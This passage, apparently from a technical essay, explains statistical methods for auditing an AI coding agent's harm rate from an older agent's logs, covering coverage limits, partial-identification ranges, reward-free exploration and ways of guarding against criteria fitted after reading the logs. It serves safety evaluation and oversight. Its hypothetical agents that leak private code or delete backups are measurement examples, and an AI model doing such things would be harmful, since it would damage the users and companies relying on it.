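If a rare harm occurs only in sessions with ratio r, then n logged sessions give about the same precision as n/r sessions of the new agent. For a rule about unblocked sessions, the company's logs are as precise as 10,000 sessions of the new agent. For a rule about what an agent does when it gives up, they are as precise as about 19,000, because the old agent gave up more often than the new one will. The same logs can therefore range from excellent to poor, depending on the later criterion.

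The average can hide much larger gaps. Suppose the new agent deletes a backup in 0.1 percent of sessions, the old agent did so in 0.001 percent, and they otherwise behave alike. The average measure is about 1.1, which is better than in the main example. But the ratio for deletions is 100, and 10,000 sessions from the old agent have a 90 percent chance of containing no deletions.

The effective sample size can rise when coverage disappears. Auditors usually compute it from the logged weights, as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². With the 50 uses of the service, it is about 7,000. If the old agent had never used the service, it would be about 9,800, because the large weights would be gone. An auditor who doesn't yet know the criterion should therefore look at the ratio for each type of behavior, and check separately for behavior with no support.

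### Covering one agent or every agent

Coverage depends on both the logs and the agent under audit. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts "single-policy" concentrability, which limits the ratio for one policy of interest, with the all-policy version, which limits it for every policy and requires much more exploratory data.

In the toy case, the difference is small. The highest possible ratio is 0.10/0.005 = 20, for an agent that always uses the service when blocked. In long sessions, the ratio can be much larger. A session with 20 yes-or-no choices, where the state includes all the earlier choices, has 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million, so at least one of them makes up no more than about a millionth of the logs. An agent that always followed that path would have a ratio of at least a million, even if the old agent had made each choice by flipping a coin.

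Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data it takes to evaluate all policies simultaneously. They assume that the logging policy can reach every state that any policy can reach. The number of sessions needed then grows at least in proportion to

H³ / (d_m × ε²),

where H is the number of steps per session, ε is the permitted error and d_m is the smallest positive occupancy of any state and action in the logging policy. Doubling the length of sessions multiplies the requirement by eight, and halving the rarest occupancy doubles it.

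An auditor of one fixed agent doesn't need this kind of guarantee, though a company using the logs to pick the best of many possible agents might. The auditor does need to know how the agent behaves before judging whether the logs are good enough.

### When situations never repeat

In a real coding session, the state includes all the text so far, so the same state almost never occurs twice and ratios for exact states are useless. The auditor instead describes each situation and action with a list of d numbers, called *features*, and fits a function that predicts future cost from them.

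Coverage now means that the logs vary in every direction of the feature space. This holds when the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[φφᵀ] is above zero, where φ is the feature vector and the average is over the logs. If that eigenvalue is zero, some combination of features is always zero in the logs, and the fit can't determine how that combination affects cost. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) shows that coverage in terms of occupancy ratios implies coverage in terms of features, so the feature version is a weaker requirement.

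For example, suppose the old agent never used the outside service but sometimes posted code on a public issue tracker. If the auditor assumes that harm depends only on the feature "code leaves the company", the auditor can infer from the posts how harmful using the service would be. This avoids the two-worlds argument, but only because the auditor has assumed, without evidence from the logs, that the two actions are equally harmful.

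Under strong assumptions, this approach provably works. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Variance-Aware Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that both the average reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of known features. With K logged sessions, the error of their estimate is at most roughly proportional to

Σₕ √(vₕᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ vₕ) / √K.

Here vₕ is the new agent's average feature vector at step h. The matrix Λₕ is like E[φφᵀ] at that step, but gives less weight to records with noisy outcomes. The bound is large when vₕ points in a direction where the logs have little data. For a coding agent, the linearity assumption would mean that the probability of every possible reply from a server or user is a linear function of a short list of features.

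### Why good coverage and a correct function can fail

A more modest assumption is *realizability*, that the class of functions the auditor fits contains the correct one. When each session has a single decision, realizability and good feature coverage are enough for an accurate estimate. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that these two conditions are not enough for longer sessions. Even if every policy's value is exactly linear in the features and feature coverage is as good as it can be, any method may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the number of decisions in a session.

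The proof constructs a hard case in which each step has d/2 ordinary situations, which the logs cover evenly, and one special situation, which the logs never contain. The special situation's features are a blend of the ordinary ones, scaled so that its predicted value is √(d/2) times theirs. The policy under evaluation starts in the special situation and stays there. To estimate the policy's value, the auditor has to extrapolate from the ordinary situations at every step, and each extrapolation multiplies the error by √(d/2).

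With eight features, the error doubles at each step and grows about a millionfold over 20 steps. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting that growth takes about a trillion samples. Determining whether the policy's value is 0 or 1 requires distinguishing a fair coin in the last step from one with a bias of about one in a million.

The special situation is missing from the logs in this example, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that an audit can be difficult even when the logs cover every situation a policy can reach. In the paper's hard case, the largest occupancy ratio is at most 16 for every policy, and the auditor only has to decide which of two candidate functions is correct. Any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

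Here is how that works, translated into harm. One of the agent's options leads at random to a situation in a hidden group, which is part of a very large set. From there, harm follows with a fixed probability. Situations outside the group never occur in real sessions, but the logs contain steps from the whole set, perhaps because someone started tests from artificial states. There are two possibilities:

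- Half of the set belongs to the group, and the probability of harm is 1/4.
- A quarter of the set belongs to the group, and the probability of harm is 1/2.

Either way, 1/8 of the logged steps from this set end in harm, because 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4 × 1/2. The other outcomes also occur at the same rates in both cases. The option's true harm rate is 25 percent in one case and 50 percent in the other, but the auditor can tell the cases apart only if the same situations recur in the logs. With 10³⁰ possible situations, the number of 30-digit strings, the paper's bound implies that any test using 500 million steps will be wrong at least a quarter of the time if the two cases are equally likely.

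Logs of complete runs from the normal starting point would make this case easy, since they would contain only situations that really occur. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data collected by running actual policies. For such data, the number of samples must grow either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the largest ratio or the length of sessions.

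Both papers describe worst cases, and auditing from real agent logs may be much easier. But good coverage and a well-chosen function alone do not give an auditor a guarantee. Researchers have identified several additional assumptions that provide one.

Wang and colleagues show that estimation works if, at each step, the logs cover the situations and actions that follow under the new policy, up to a factor Cₕ. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of these factors, so over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step multiplies the bound by about 7, and a factor of 1.5 by about 3,300. This assumption is realistic for a slightly updated agent, but not for one that behaves in new ways.

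The guarantee for fitted Q evaluation assumed *completeness* by setting the mismatch m to zero. Completeness means that if a round starts from any function in the auditor's class, the expected sums to be fitted also belong to the class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class can violate completeness more severely, because the expected sums for each added function must also belong to the class.

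*Pushforward concentrability* requires the logs to contain every state that could follow any state and action, in reasonable proportion to its probability. The requirement doesn't depend on the policy under audit. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is always at least as demanding as ordinary concentrability and can be far more so. Logs from a coding agent that reads web pages would hardly ever satisfy it.

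*A known class of occupancy ratios.* Some methods assume the auditor can write down a set of candidate functions that includes the true ratio between the two agents' occupancies. Foster and colleagues warn that without prior knowledge this set may have to be extremely large.

The kind of coverage that Foster and colleagues assume is also enough, together with realizability, if the same action in the same state always has the same result. A coding agent comes close to meeting this condition when it works in a sealed test environment that is restored from the same snapshot each time, but an agent that interacts with live servers and people does not.

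### Finding a safe agent in incomplete logs

If a company is free to choose the new agent, its logs need to cover only one policy that is both good and safe. Ko and colleagues studied whether an algorithm can find such a policy.

The algorithm in the frozen-lake and car-racing experiments based its penalties on each candidate policy's estimated violations. But candidates in the middle of the search may do things the logs don't cover, which makes their estimated violations, and therefore the penalties, unreliable. To avoid this, methods of this type generally need logs that cover all the candidates.

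Ko and colleagues' algorithm searches over occupancy ratios and policies together, without having to evaluate the intermediate candidates. It considers only ratios up to a bound C*, which keeps the search close to the logs. With n logged steps, the final policy earns at most ε less reward than the best safe policy and exceeds each safety limit by at most ε, where ε is roughly proportional to C*/√n. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data. A company that can't accept any excess could tighten its limits by ε.

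The guarantee requires that the logs cover an optimal safe policy, with a known bound on the ratio, and that some policy satisfy every limit by a margin. The auditor's function class must also contain the correct values for every policy in the search, a much stronger condition than realizability for one policy. Partial coverage therefore requires stronger assumptions about the functions.

In tests on eight simulated robot tasks, the algorithm was the only one of eight methods to stay within the safety limit, a cap on unsafe behavior, on every task. It was also cautious, averaging a normalized reward of 0.30. A method that imitated only the safe runs in the data averaged 0.52 and met the limit on average, though not on every task. The data came from several expert policies trained under different safety limits, so they probably contained more safe behavior than one company's logs would.

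This result doesn't help the auditor of the new coding agent if the logs contain no uses of the service. The algorithm could recommend an agent that also avoids the service, but it can't estimate how harmful the company's actual agent would be.

### Reporting a range

If the logs don't determine the harm rate, the auditor can still report every rate consistent with them. Statisticians call this *partial identification*. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the new policy's expected outcome into a part the logs support and a part they don't. The auditor estimates the supported part in the usual way. For the unsupported part, the simplest method assumes the lowest possible harm to get a lower bound and the highest possible harm to get an upper bound.

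In the case where the logs contain no uses of the service, the supported part is 0 and the unsupported part covers 5 percent of sessions, so the range is 0 to 5 percent. That range is too wide to show whether the agent meets a limit of 0.5 percent. But if the new agent used the service in 4 percent of blocked sessions, the range would be 0 to 0.4 percent, and the agent would pass even if every use were harmful. A small gap in coverage is acceptable if the agent stays within the limit when the auditor counts the whole gap as harm. The calculation works for any later criterion about the service because it doesn't depend on the criterion's content.

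Long sessions are harder for the logs to cover. Once the new agent does something the old agent never did, the logs may not cover anything that follows, so the auditor has to count the whole run as possibly harmful. If the new agent has a 1 percent chance of doing this at each of 20 steps, it will happen in about 18 percent of runs.

To narrow the range, the auditor has to assume something about the unsupported part. Khan and colleagues focus on *smoothness*, the assumption that similar situations have similar average outcomes. If the harm rate can change by at most L per unit of distance, its highest possible value in an uncovered situation x is the smallest value of

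harm rate at x′ + L × distance(x, x′)

over all covered situations x′. The lower bound subtracts the second term and takes the largest value.

Suppose the old agent used the outside service only for code that scored below 0.3 on a sensitivity scale from 0 to 1, and that 10 percent of its uses near 0.3 were harmful. The new agent also uses the service for code with scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, in 1 percent of all sessions. The rest of its behavior causes harm in 0.1 percent of sessions. Leaving aside sampling error, the upper bound on its harm rate depends on the assumption:

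| Assumption | Highest harm rate in the uncovered sessions, on average | Upper bound on new agent's harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1.1% |
| L = 3 | 40% | 0.5% |
| L = 1 | 20% | 0.3% |

The agent meets the 0.5 percent limit if L is at most 3. Khan and colleagues recommend presenting results this way, by working out how smooth the outcomes would have to be for the policy to pass and then asking whether that is plausible. The logs can show that a value of L is too low, if harm rates within the covered region already change faster than it allows, but not that a value is high enough, because harm might rise more steeply where there are no data.

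One could instead assume that harm never decreases as sensitivity rises. In the example, at least 10 percent of the uncovered uses would then be harmful, which raises the lower bound on the agent's harm rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The assumption leaves the upper bound at 1.1 percent, so it could help show that an agent breaks a rule but not that it complies.

Khan and colleagues tested the smoothness assumption on data from Yahoo's front page, where the outcome was whether a visitor clicked on a news article. They simulated a logging policy that never showed certain articles to some visitors, then evaluated policies that did show them. Between 4.3 and 16.8 percent of the data points lacked support. Assuming L = 1 narrowed the ranges by 73.5 to 91.5 percent. A model that predicted the missing clicks overestimated how well the new policies would do.

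This would probably work less well for coding agents. The Yahoo data described each visitor by five numbers between 0 and 1. Khan and colleagues caution that with very many dimensions, most points are far apart, so the bounds become loose, and that outcomes may differ sharply between categories. Agent logs have both problems. A command that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a whole disk can differ by a few characters, so an auditor would need to measure distance by consequences rather than wording.

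Another option is to evaluate a policy that the logs do support in place of the original. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that do this and notes that it is different from evaluating the original. For instance, the company could release the new agent with the outside service disabled and evaluate that version.

The company could also just compare two agents to see which is more harmful. Suppose it already runs an intermediate version that uses the service in 3 percent of sessions, but has logs only from the old agent, which never used the service. The harm rate is between 0 and 3 percent for the intermediate version and between 0 and 5 percent for the new one. If the new agent uses the service wherever the intermediate version would, plus in another 2 percent of sessions, the shared uses cancel out, and the new agent's rate is higher by between 0 and 2 percentage points. Li proves that, in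 general, the width of the range for the difference depends only on how often the two policies disagree about unsupported actions.

Li used this to design a fallback. The new policy makes its own choice where it agrees with the baseline policy or where the logs support both choices, and otherwise it does what the baseline would do. In five tests on public tool-calling tasks with gaps in the logs, neither policy's value could be determined, but the difference between them could. Sampling error was still too large to certify an improvement in any of the study's 15 runs on these tasks. The fallback also retains whatever harm the baseline causes, which matters in a safety audit because a limit of 0.5 percent applies to total harm.

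## What does it cost not to know the criterion in advance?

Suppose the coding agent's logs cover everything the new agent will do. The company still doesn't know which rules it will write next year, so it wants estimates that hold for all of them. An agent's occupancy doesn't depend on the rule, so one accurate estimate of it can serve every rule about recorded states and actions. But such an estimate takes more data than evaluating one known rule, modestly more if it only has to work for a fixed list of possible rules and potentially enormously more if it has to work for every conceivable rule.

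### One estimate for every cost function

Write d for the agent's true occupancy and d̂ for the auditor's estimate of it. If c is a cost function with values between 0 and 1, the error in the expected cost per step is

Σ [d̂(s, a) − d(s, a)] × c(s, a).

To make this error as large as possible, set c to 1 wherever the estimate is too high and to 0 everywhere else. The error is then the sum of all the overestimates. Both occupancies add up to 1, so the overestimates and the underestimates have the same total, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences:

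largest error over all c = ½ × Σ |d̂(s, a) − d(s, a)|.

Statisticians call the right-hand side the *total variation distance* between d̂ and d.

In the toy case, the new agent uses the outside service in 5 percent of sessions, does something else when blocked in 5 percent, and is not blocked in 90 percent. Suppose the auditor estimates these shares as 5.6, 4.8 and 89.6 percent. The distance between the true and estimated shares is ½ × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6 percentage points, so the estimated harm rate is off by at most 0.6 points under any rule. A rule that bans the service outright produces this maximum error. Under the rule about private code, where 20 percent of uses are harmful, the error is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 points.

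That last figure treats the 20 percent as known. If a rule's verdict follows from the recorded state and action, as with a ban on the service, the auditor can simply compute the cost. Otherwise reviewers have to label sessions, and the average cost becomes an estimate with its own error. (If the logs omit a fact that the rule depends on, labeling doesn't help either.)

Costs add up over a session of H steps, so the error in the total cost can be H times the distance. For rules that judge a whole run, the same formula applies to the shares of different kinds of run.

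### How much more data it takes

The simplest case is an auditor who judges the old agent from its own runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the recorded harm rate under a fixed rule differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2 × exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent runs. For M rules at once, the auditor divides the permitted 5 percent error among them, which is called a *union bound*. The number of runs needed is then

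n = ln(2M/0.05) / (2ε²).

The table gives results for an accuracy of 1 percentage point. In its last two rows, every run belongs to one of 1,000 kinds, and a rule classifies some kinds as harmful.

| Rules the estimate must serve | Number of rules | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rule fixed in advance | 1 | 18,400 |
| Any rule on a list of 1,000 | 1,000 | 53,000 |
| Any rule that declares at most three kinds harmful | 167 million | 113,000 |
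| Any rule that declares any set of kinds harmful | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3.5 million |

Doubling the number of rules adds only about 3,500 runs. The last row needs so many runs because going from one rule to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,000 doublings. Bounding the total variation distance directly reduces the requirement from 3.5 million runs to about 2.9 million, but the requirement still grows roughly in proportion to the number of kinds.

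Some infinite families of rules require no extra runs. Suppose every run has a recorded severity score, and each rule counts a run as harmful if the score is above that rule's cutoff. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees the same accuracy for every cutoff at once with the same 18,400 runs, so the company could choose the cutoff after seeing the data.

Hoeffding's inequality also covers harm rates near 50 percent, where the noise is greatest, so it calls for far more runs than are needed to show that a rare harm is rare.

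### Exploring without a reward

To judge agents other than the recorded one, the auditor needs to know what happens after actions the recorded agent rarely takes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, have found ways to gather such data before anyone knows how it will be used. Their results also apply to costs, because a cost is a negative reward.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, a learner acts in an environment and records states and actions, without any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy for it without any more runs. Their algorithm works as follows:

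1. For every state and every step of a session, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. Run an existing learning algorithm on this reward to find policies that reach the state about as often as possible.
2. Pool these policies, modified to choose evenly among all actions in their target state. For each new run, pick one at random and record what happens.
3. Estimate the probability of each next state by counting.
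4. When a reward function arrives, compute a good policy for it in the estimated environment.

Some states are very unlikely to be reached under any policy. The algorithm doesn't guarantee good coverage of these states, because they have little effect on any policy's average reward. For every other state and action, any policy's occupancy is at most 2SAH times that of the data, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The algorithm thus collects data with all-policy concentrability, which ordinary logs usually lack.

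Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated environment then gives the average reward of every policy under every reward function to within ε. An auditor could hardly ask for more, since this covers any agent and any later cost function, including one that somebody writes in response to earlier results. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the number of exploratory runs is

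H⁵S²A / ε².

If the learner knows the reward in advance, about H²SA/ε² runs are enough. An algorithm that must work for any reward chosen later needs at least H²S²A/ε² runs, which is more by a factor of S, the number of states. With 1,000 states, it needs at least 1,000 times as much data.

The factor of S arises for the same reason as the 3.5 million runs in the table. With one known reward, the learner only has to estimate the average future reward after each action, but with an unknown reward it has to estimate the whole distribution over next states, because a later reward could depend on any part of it. Estimating a distribution over S states to within a given total variation distance takes about S times as many samples as estimating a single average. The proof of the lower bound uses actions that lead to many end states with nearly equal probability, and a very large number of reward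 functions that assign different rewards to those states.

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, reduce the number of runs to about (SAH⁴/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. They also show how to calculate a limit on the error from the data. For each state and action, working backward from the last step, this limit is the sum of two parts:

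- the uncertainty about the next state, which shrinks as the number of visits grows;
- the average limit at the next state, assuming the agent takes whichever action has the highest limit there.

The algorithm sets the limit on the error to its largest possible value for any state and action it has not visited. This limit holds for every policy and every reward function. The algorithm keeps exploring where the limit is highest until the limit at the start of a session falls below ε/2.

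The calculation needs only counts, so an auditor could also apply it to existing logs. The result would often be useless, because a single untried action in a common situation can make the limit very large. For one known agent, the auditor can get a smaller limit by assuming the agent's own next action instead of the worst one, an intermediate step in the proof by Kaufmann and colleagues.

### A list of tasks

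A company might accept data that serve a long list of criteria instead of every possible one. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) study this version in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, with N tasks, each with its own reward function.

The algorithm, UCBZero, keeps a score for each state and action that measures how much there is still to learn from that point on. All scores start at H, the highest possible value, and the algorithm always takes the action with the highest score. After each step, it moves that action's score toward the next state's score plus a bonus. The bonus depends only on the number of visits and shrinks as they increase, so exploration needs no reward. Afterward, the algorithm goes through the same recorded runs once for each task, using that task's rewards to produce a policy.

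For N tasks, UCBZero needs at most about log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² runs, and any algorithm needs at least about log(N) × H²SA/ε². These bounds have a factor of log N where the bounds for every possible reward have a factor of S. For 1,000 tasks, log N is only 6.9. The two sets of bounds are consistent because the lower bound for every possible reward uses exponentially many reward functions in S, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to S.

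The two papers also differ in what the learner receives. Jin and colleagues assume that it gets the reward function itself, while Zhang and colleagues assume that it sees only noisy sample rewards for the recorded steps. An auditor who relies on reviewers' labels also has only noisy samples, and in that setting no amount of data is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

For example, suppose each use of the outside service has an independent 50% chance of being harmful under each of many unrelated rules. The old agent used the service in 50 sessions, and the probability that all 50 uses were harmless under any given rule is about 1 in 10¹⁵. With an unlimited number of rules, this will happen for some of them, and the logs will make it falsely look as if using the service never breaks those rules.

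### Adding safety limits

A safety criterion usually comes with a limit, and a company may have several limits while also wanting the agent to be useful. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) shows how to use reward-free exploration for this problem. Each step now has d measured outcomes, such as leaks, deletions and spending, and the user specifies which average totals are acceptable.

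After exploring, their algorithm works much like Le and colleagues' method for learning under limits. In each round, it combines the d outcomes into a single weighted reward, computes a good policy for that reward from the stored data, and shifts the weights toward the outcome furthest outside its limit. But it measures the violations by running the policy once rather than estimating them from the logs. If some policy satisfies the limits, the final mixture of policies violates them by at most ε.

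The exploration phase takes about min(d, S) × H⁴SA/ε² runs. With three kinds of outcome (d = 3) and 1,000 states (S = 1,000), the factor for not knowing the criterion is 3 instead of 1,000. The factor is this small because every reward the algorithm might have to handle is a weighted sum of the same three outcomes.

The method can't work from old logs alone, however, because each round includes a new run. It takes about H²/ε² rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For 20-step sessions and an ε of 0.2, that is 10,000 new runs. An auditor could perhaps replace them with estimates from the stored data, but Miryoosefi and Jin's guarantee doesn't cover that.

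All these rates depend on the number of states, which is far too large in real coding sessions, so researchers have turned to features here too. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves that when an environment's transition probabilities are linear in d known features, any algorithm needs at least about H²d/ε² runs. This bound does not include the number of states, but the transition probabilities themselves must have the linear structure. The paper also describes an earlier proof that if only the optimal policy's value is linear in the features, exploring without a reward can take a number of runs that is exponential in H.

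### Using logs that already exist

An auditor of old logs can't choose how to explore. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) derives the corresponding rates for data already collected by some logging policy. It uses the same method as steps 3 and 4 above, estimating the environment by counting and then planning in it. As before, d_m is the smallest positive occupancy in the logs.

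| Rewards the data must serve | Runs needed when exploring | Logged runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One known reward | H²SA/ε² | H²/(d_m ε²) |
| Any of N listed rewards | log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² | log(N) × H²/(d_m ε²) |
| Every reward | H⁵S²A/ε² | S × H²/(d_m ε²) |

Not knowing the reward again costs a factor of log N or S. (The powers of H aren't directly comparable, because Yin and Wang assume that the environment behaves the same way at every step of a session.)

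The table is about finding a good policy for each reward. Yin and Wang also consider evaluating every policy accurately at once. Any method that estimates the environment then needs at least about S × H²/(d_m ε²) runs, even if the reward is known. In their proof, the largest error for any policy is at least the total variation distance between the true and estimated next-state probabilities, so varying the policy has much the same effect as varying the reward. For a single policy and a known reward, Yin and colleagues had already shown that about H²/(d_m ε²) runs are enough. An auditor who fixes both the agent and the criterion in advance therefore avoids the factor of S.

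A small d_m is likely to be a bigger problem than the factor for an unknown criterion. When the logs contain every state-action pair, 1/d_m is at least SA, and it equals SA if the logs are spread evenly over the pairs. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that minimum is 10,000. If the old agent takes some action in some state only once in a million steps, 1/d_m is at least a million, so the logs must be at least 100 times larger than if they were even. If the old agent never reaches a state that another agent could reach, the guarantees don't apply.

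Running an agent without a safety criterion in mind doesn't make its logs exploratory. The old coding agent was trying to finish its tasks, and Zhang and colleagues point out that data gathered for one task can neglect parts of the environment that matter for another. Adding some randomness to the agent's choices doesn't solve this, because, as Jin and colleagues note, an agent moving at random can take exponentially long to reach a distant part of its environment.

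In the toy case, a company that wanted exploratory data might have made the old agent use the outside service in half of all blocked sessions. The logs would then contain 500 uses instead of 50, and the standard error of the new agent's estimated harm rate would fall from 0.32 to 0.10 percentage points. But the old agent would also have caused harm in about 100 sessions instead of ten.

Even where exploring is safe, it can take an impractical amount of data. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and an ε of 0.2, the lower bound for being able to find a good policy for any later reward is about 100 billion runs, ignoring constants. A company that only wants to judge one agent can run that agent instead, since those runs show its occupancy without any exploration.

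### Writing the criterion after reading the logs

The usual confidence level holds if the criterion comes from outside the logs, for instance from a new law, but not if somebody shapes the criterion to fit what they found in the logs.

Suppose a company considers 20 definitions of harm, and the old agent's true harm rate is just above the limit under each of them. A test at 95 percent confidence passes the agent by luck up to 5 percent of the time. If the 20 tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A company that reports only the definition that passed will present the result as a certificate with 95 percent confidence. This can happen without any intent to cheat. A reviewer might revise the definition several times after finding that it flags harmless sessions, and each revision gives the agent another chance to pass by luck.

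In an extreme case, a rule counts a session as harmful unless it exactly matches one of the logged sessions. The recorded harm rate is 0, but the true rate is close to 100 percent because long sessions almost never repeat word for word. The total variation distance between the logged sessions and future ones is also close to 1, so no useful bound can cover every possible rule about long sessions.

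**Uniform bounds** solve the problem by covering every rule in a family that the auditor fixes in advance, so the auditor can pick any of those rules after reading the logs. For example, the family could contain every rule of up to 50 words, applied to each session by a deterministic classifier that the auditor also chooses in advance. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ such rules.

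If the classifier finds no violation of the chosen rule, the auditor needs about 92,000 sessions to certify the company's limit of 0.5 percent, compared with about 600 for a single rule fixed in advance. *TraceDance* had enough OpenClaw sessions to meet the larger requirement, but not enough Claude Code sessions. The calculation assumes that sessions are independent. It certifies only the rate at which the classifier finds violations, which may differ from the true rate if the classifier makes mistakes.

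The same approach works when the company uses the logs to choose the agent. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) studies how to certify that a high percentile of an agent's costs stays within a budget when the company picks the agent from K candidates using the same logs. The amount of data proven to be enough grows with the logarithm of K. At 95 percent confidence, choosing among 125 candidates takes about 2.3 times as much data as testing one. The company must fix the list of candidates and any cost thresholds without looking at the logs. In simulations, reusing the logs without correcting for the choice of candidate failed.

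Bourigault and Bourigault also found that keeping only summaries of logs can greatly increase the data needed for certification. Suppose a company stores, for each candidate, only the importance weights of sessions that stayed within budget. In a family of hard cases, certifying a 99th percentile then takes on the order of 99 times as much data, because the summaries don't show which actions led to the rare sessions that went over budget. Storing two more numbers for each candidate, the sum of all the weights and the sum of their squares, is enough to recover the standard certificate.

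**Held-out logs** allow criteria of any complexity. Reviewers read half of the sessions and write whatever criterion they like, then the company tests it once on the other half. If the old agent's harm rate in the unread half is the same as before, that half contains 5 harmful sessions out of 5,000, and the upper bound on the rate is 0.21 percent. With a rule fixed in advance, the company could use all 10,000 sessions, and the upper bound would be 0.17 percent.

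Labeling can take the most work. *Certified Safety Curation* uses only 200 runs, each labeled yes or no for whether it went over budget, to choose a cutoff for selecting safe training data. It does not certify the selected data if they can't meet the required safety level. For the coding agent, 200 harmless sessions would only show that the harm rate is below about 1.5 percent.

Held-out sessions no longer count as held out if the company revises the criterion after seeing them. The company can still make several attempts if it announces a maximum in advance, has somebody else run the tests and report only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. With a maximum of 20 attempts, each test gets a twentieth of the permitted error, and the bound rises to 0.30 percent. Splitting the logs by customer or project is also better than splitting them by session, because otherwise the reviewers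 may read near-copies of the held-out sessions.

**Fresh data** are the cleanest remedy, because nobody can have fitted a criterion to runs that hadn't happened yet. They also help if the company can't tell who has read the old logs, or if it trained the new agent on them. But new runs cost money and may cause harm, and the old agent might no longer be available. New runs also show how an agent behaves under present conditions, which may differ from those in the logs.

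The table compares these approaches for the old agent, assuming that 0.1 percent of the tested sessions are harmful.

| Approach | Sessions tested | Upper bound on harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion fixed before reading | 10,000 | 0.17% |
| Uniform bound, 1,000 listed rules | 10,000 | 0.29% |
| Uniform bound, all 50-word rules | 10,000 | 5% |
| Held-out half, one attempt | 5,000 | 0.21% |
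| Held-out half, up to 20 attempts | 5,000 | 0.30% |
| Fresh runs | 10,000 | 0.17% |

In this example, a uniform bound is tighter than a single held-out test only if the list contains about eight rules or fewer. A company that expects to write new criteria later is therefore usually better off holding back some of its logs, but it has to do so before anyone reads them.

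## Do these methods work for language-model agents?

So far, the coding agent has had two states and a handful of actions. A real one reads pages of text before each step, answers in text, and may take hundreds of steps in a session. The earlier formulas still hold, but whether the agent's logs contain enough information to make them useful depends mostly on what changes between the recorded agent and the audited one.

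### States, actions and policies made of text

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe the agent's choice at step t as a draw from a policy that sees the whole history,

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is something the agent observed, such as an instruction, a web page or an error message, and each a is something it wrote. An action is therefore a piece of text, often some reasoning followed by a tool call with its arguments. The policy is the language model plus everything else that shapes its output, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and the program that runs the loop. Rewording the system prompt changes the policy.

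The state has to include all of this history because the model can respond to any part of it. A password that the agent read at step 3 can appear in a command at step 150. Even the full history leaves out parts of the environment, such as files the agent never opened and the condition of remote servers, so researchers call the environment *partially observable*.

Two runs of the same task rarely share a history for long. Suppose that at every step an agent writes its most likely text with probability 0.9. Two runs then match at a given step with probability at most 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and at all of the first 20 steps with probability at most 2 percent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models on 200 questions, with an average of ten runs per model and question. The average number of distinct action sequences per question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2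 for Llama 3.1 70B.

After two runs diverge, the agent is acting under different conditions in each. *GraphACM* (2026), a method for measuring how consistently an agent behaves, handles this by merging states it treats as equivalent. An auditor could do the same, but which states are equivalent depends on the rule being checked. Two sessions that differ only in whether the code is private are equivalent for a rule about deleted backups but very different for a rule about leaks.

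### When the probabilities exist

Importance weights require the old agent's probability of each recorded action. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Anyone with the old model, the exact history and the sampling settings can calculate this probability later.

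Often nobody outside the developer has all of these. Liu and colleagues list closed commercial models, deleted model versions and hidden tokenizers as reasons the probabilities may be unavailable. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because if the provider withholds the text the model wrote before its tool call, the probability of that call is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

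Under deterministic decoding, the model always writes its most likely next token, so the recorded text had probability 1 and every other text had probability 0. The old agent's choices then no longer amount to a small randomized experiment, and any other text the new agent might write lacks support. Random sampling is of limited help. *The Replay Gap* (2026) points out that the set of possible texts is unbounded, so the old agent gives a vanishingly small probability to most of what another model would write.

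### How fast the weights grow

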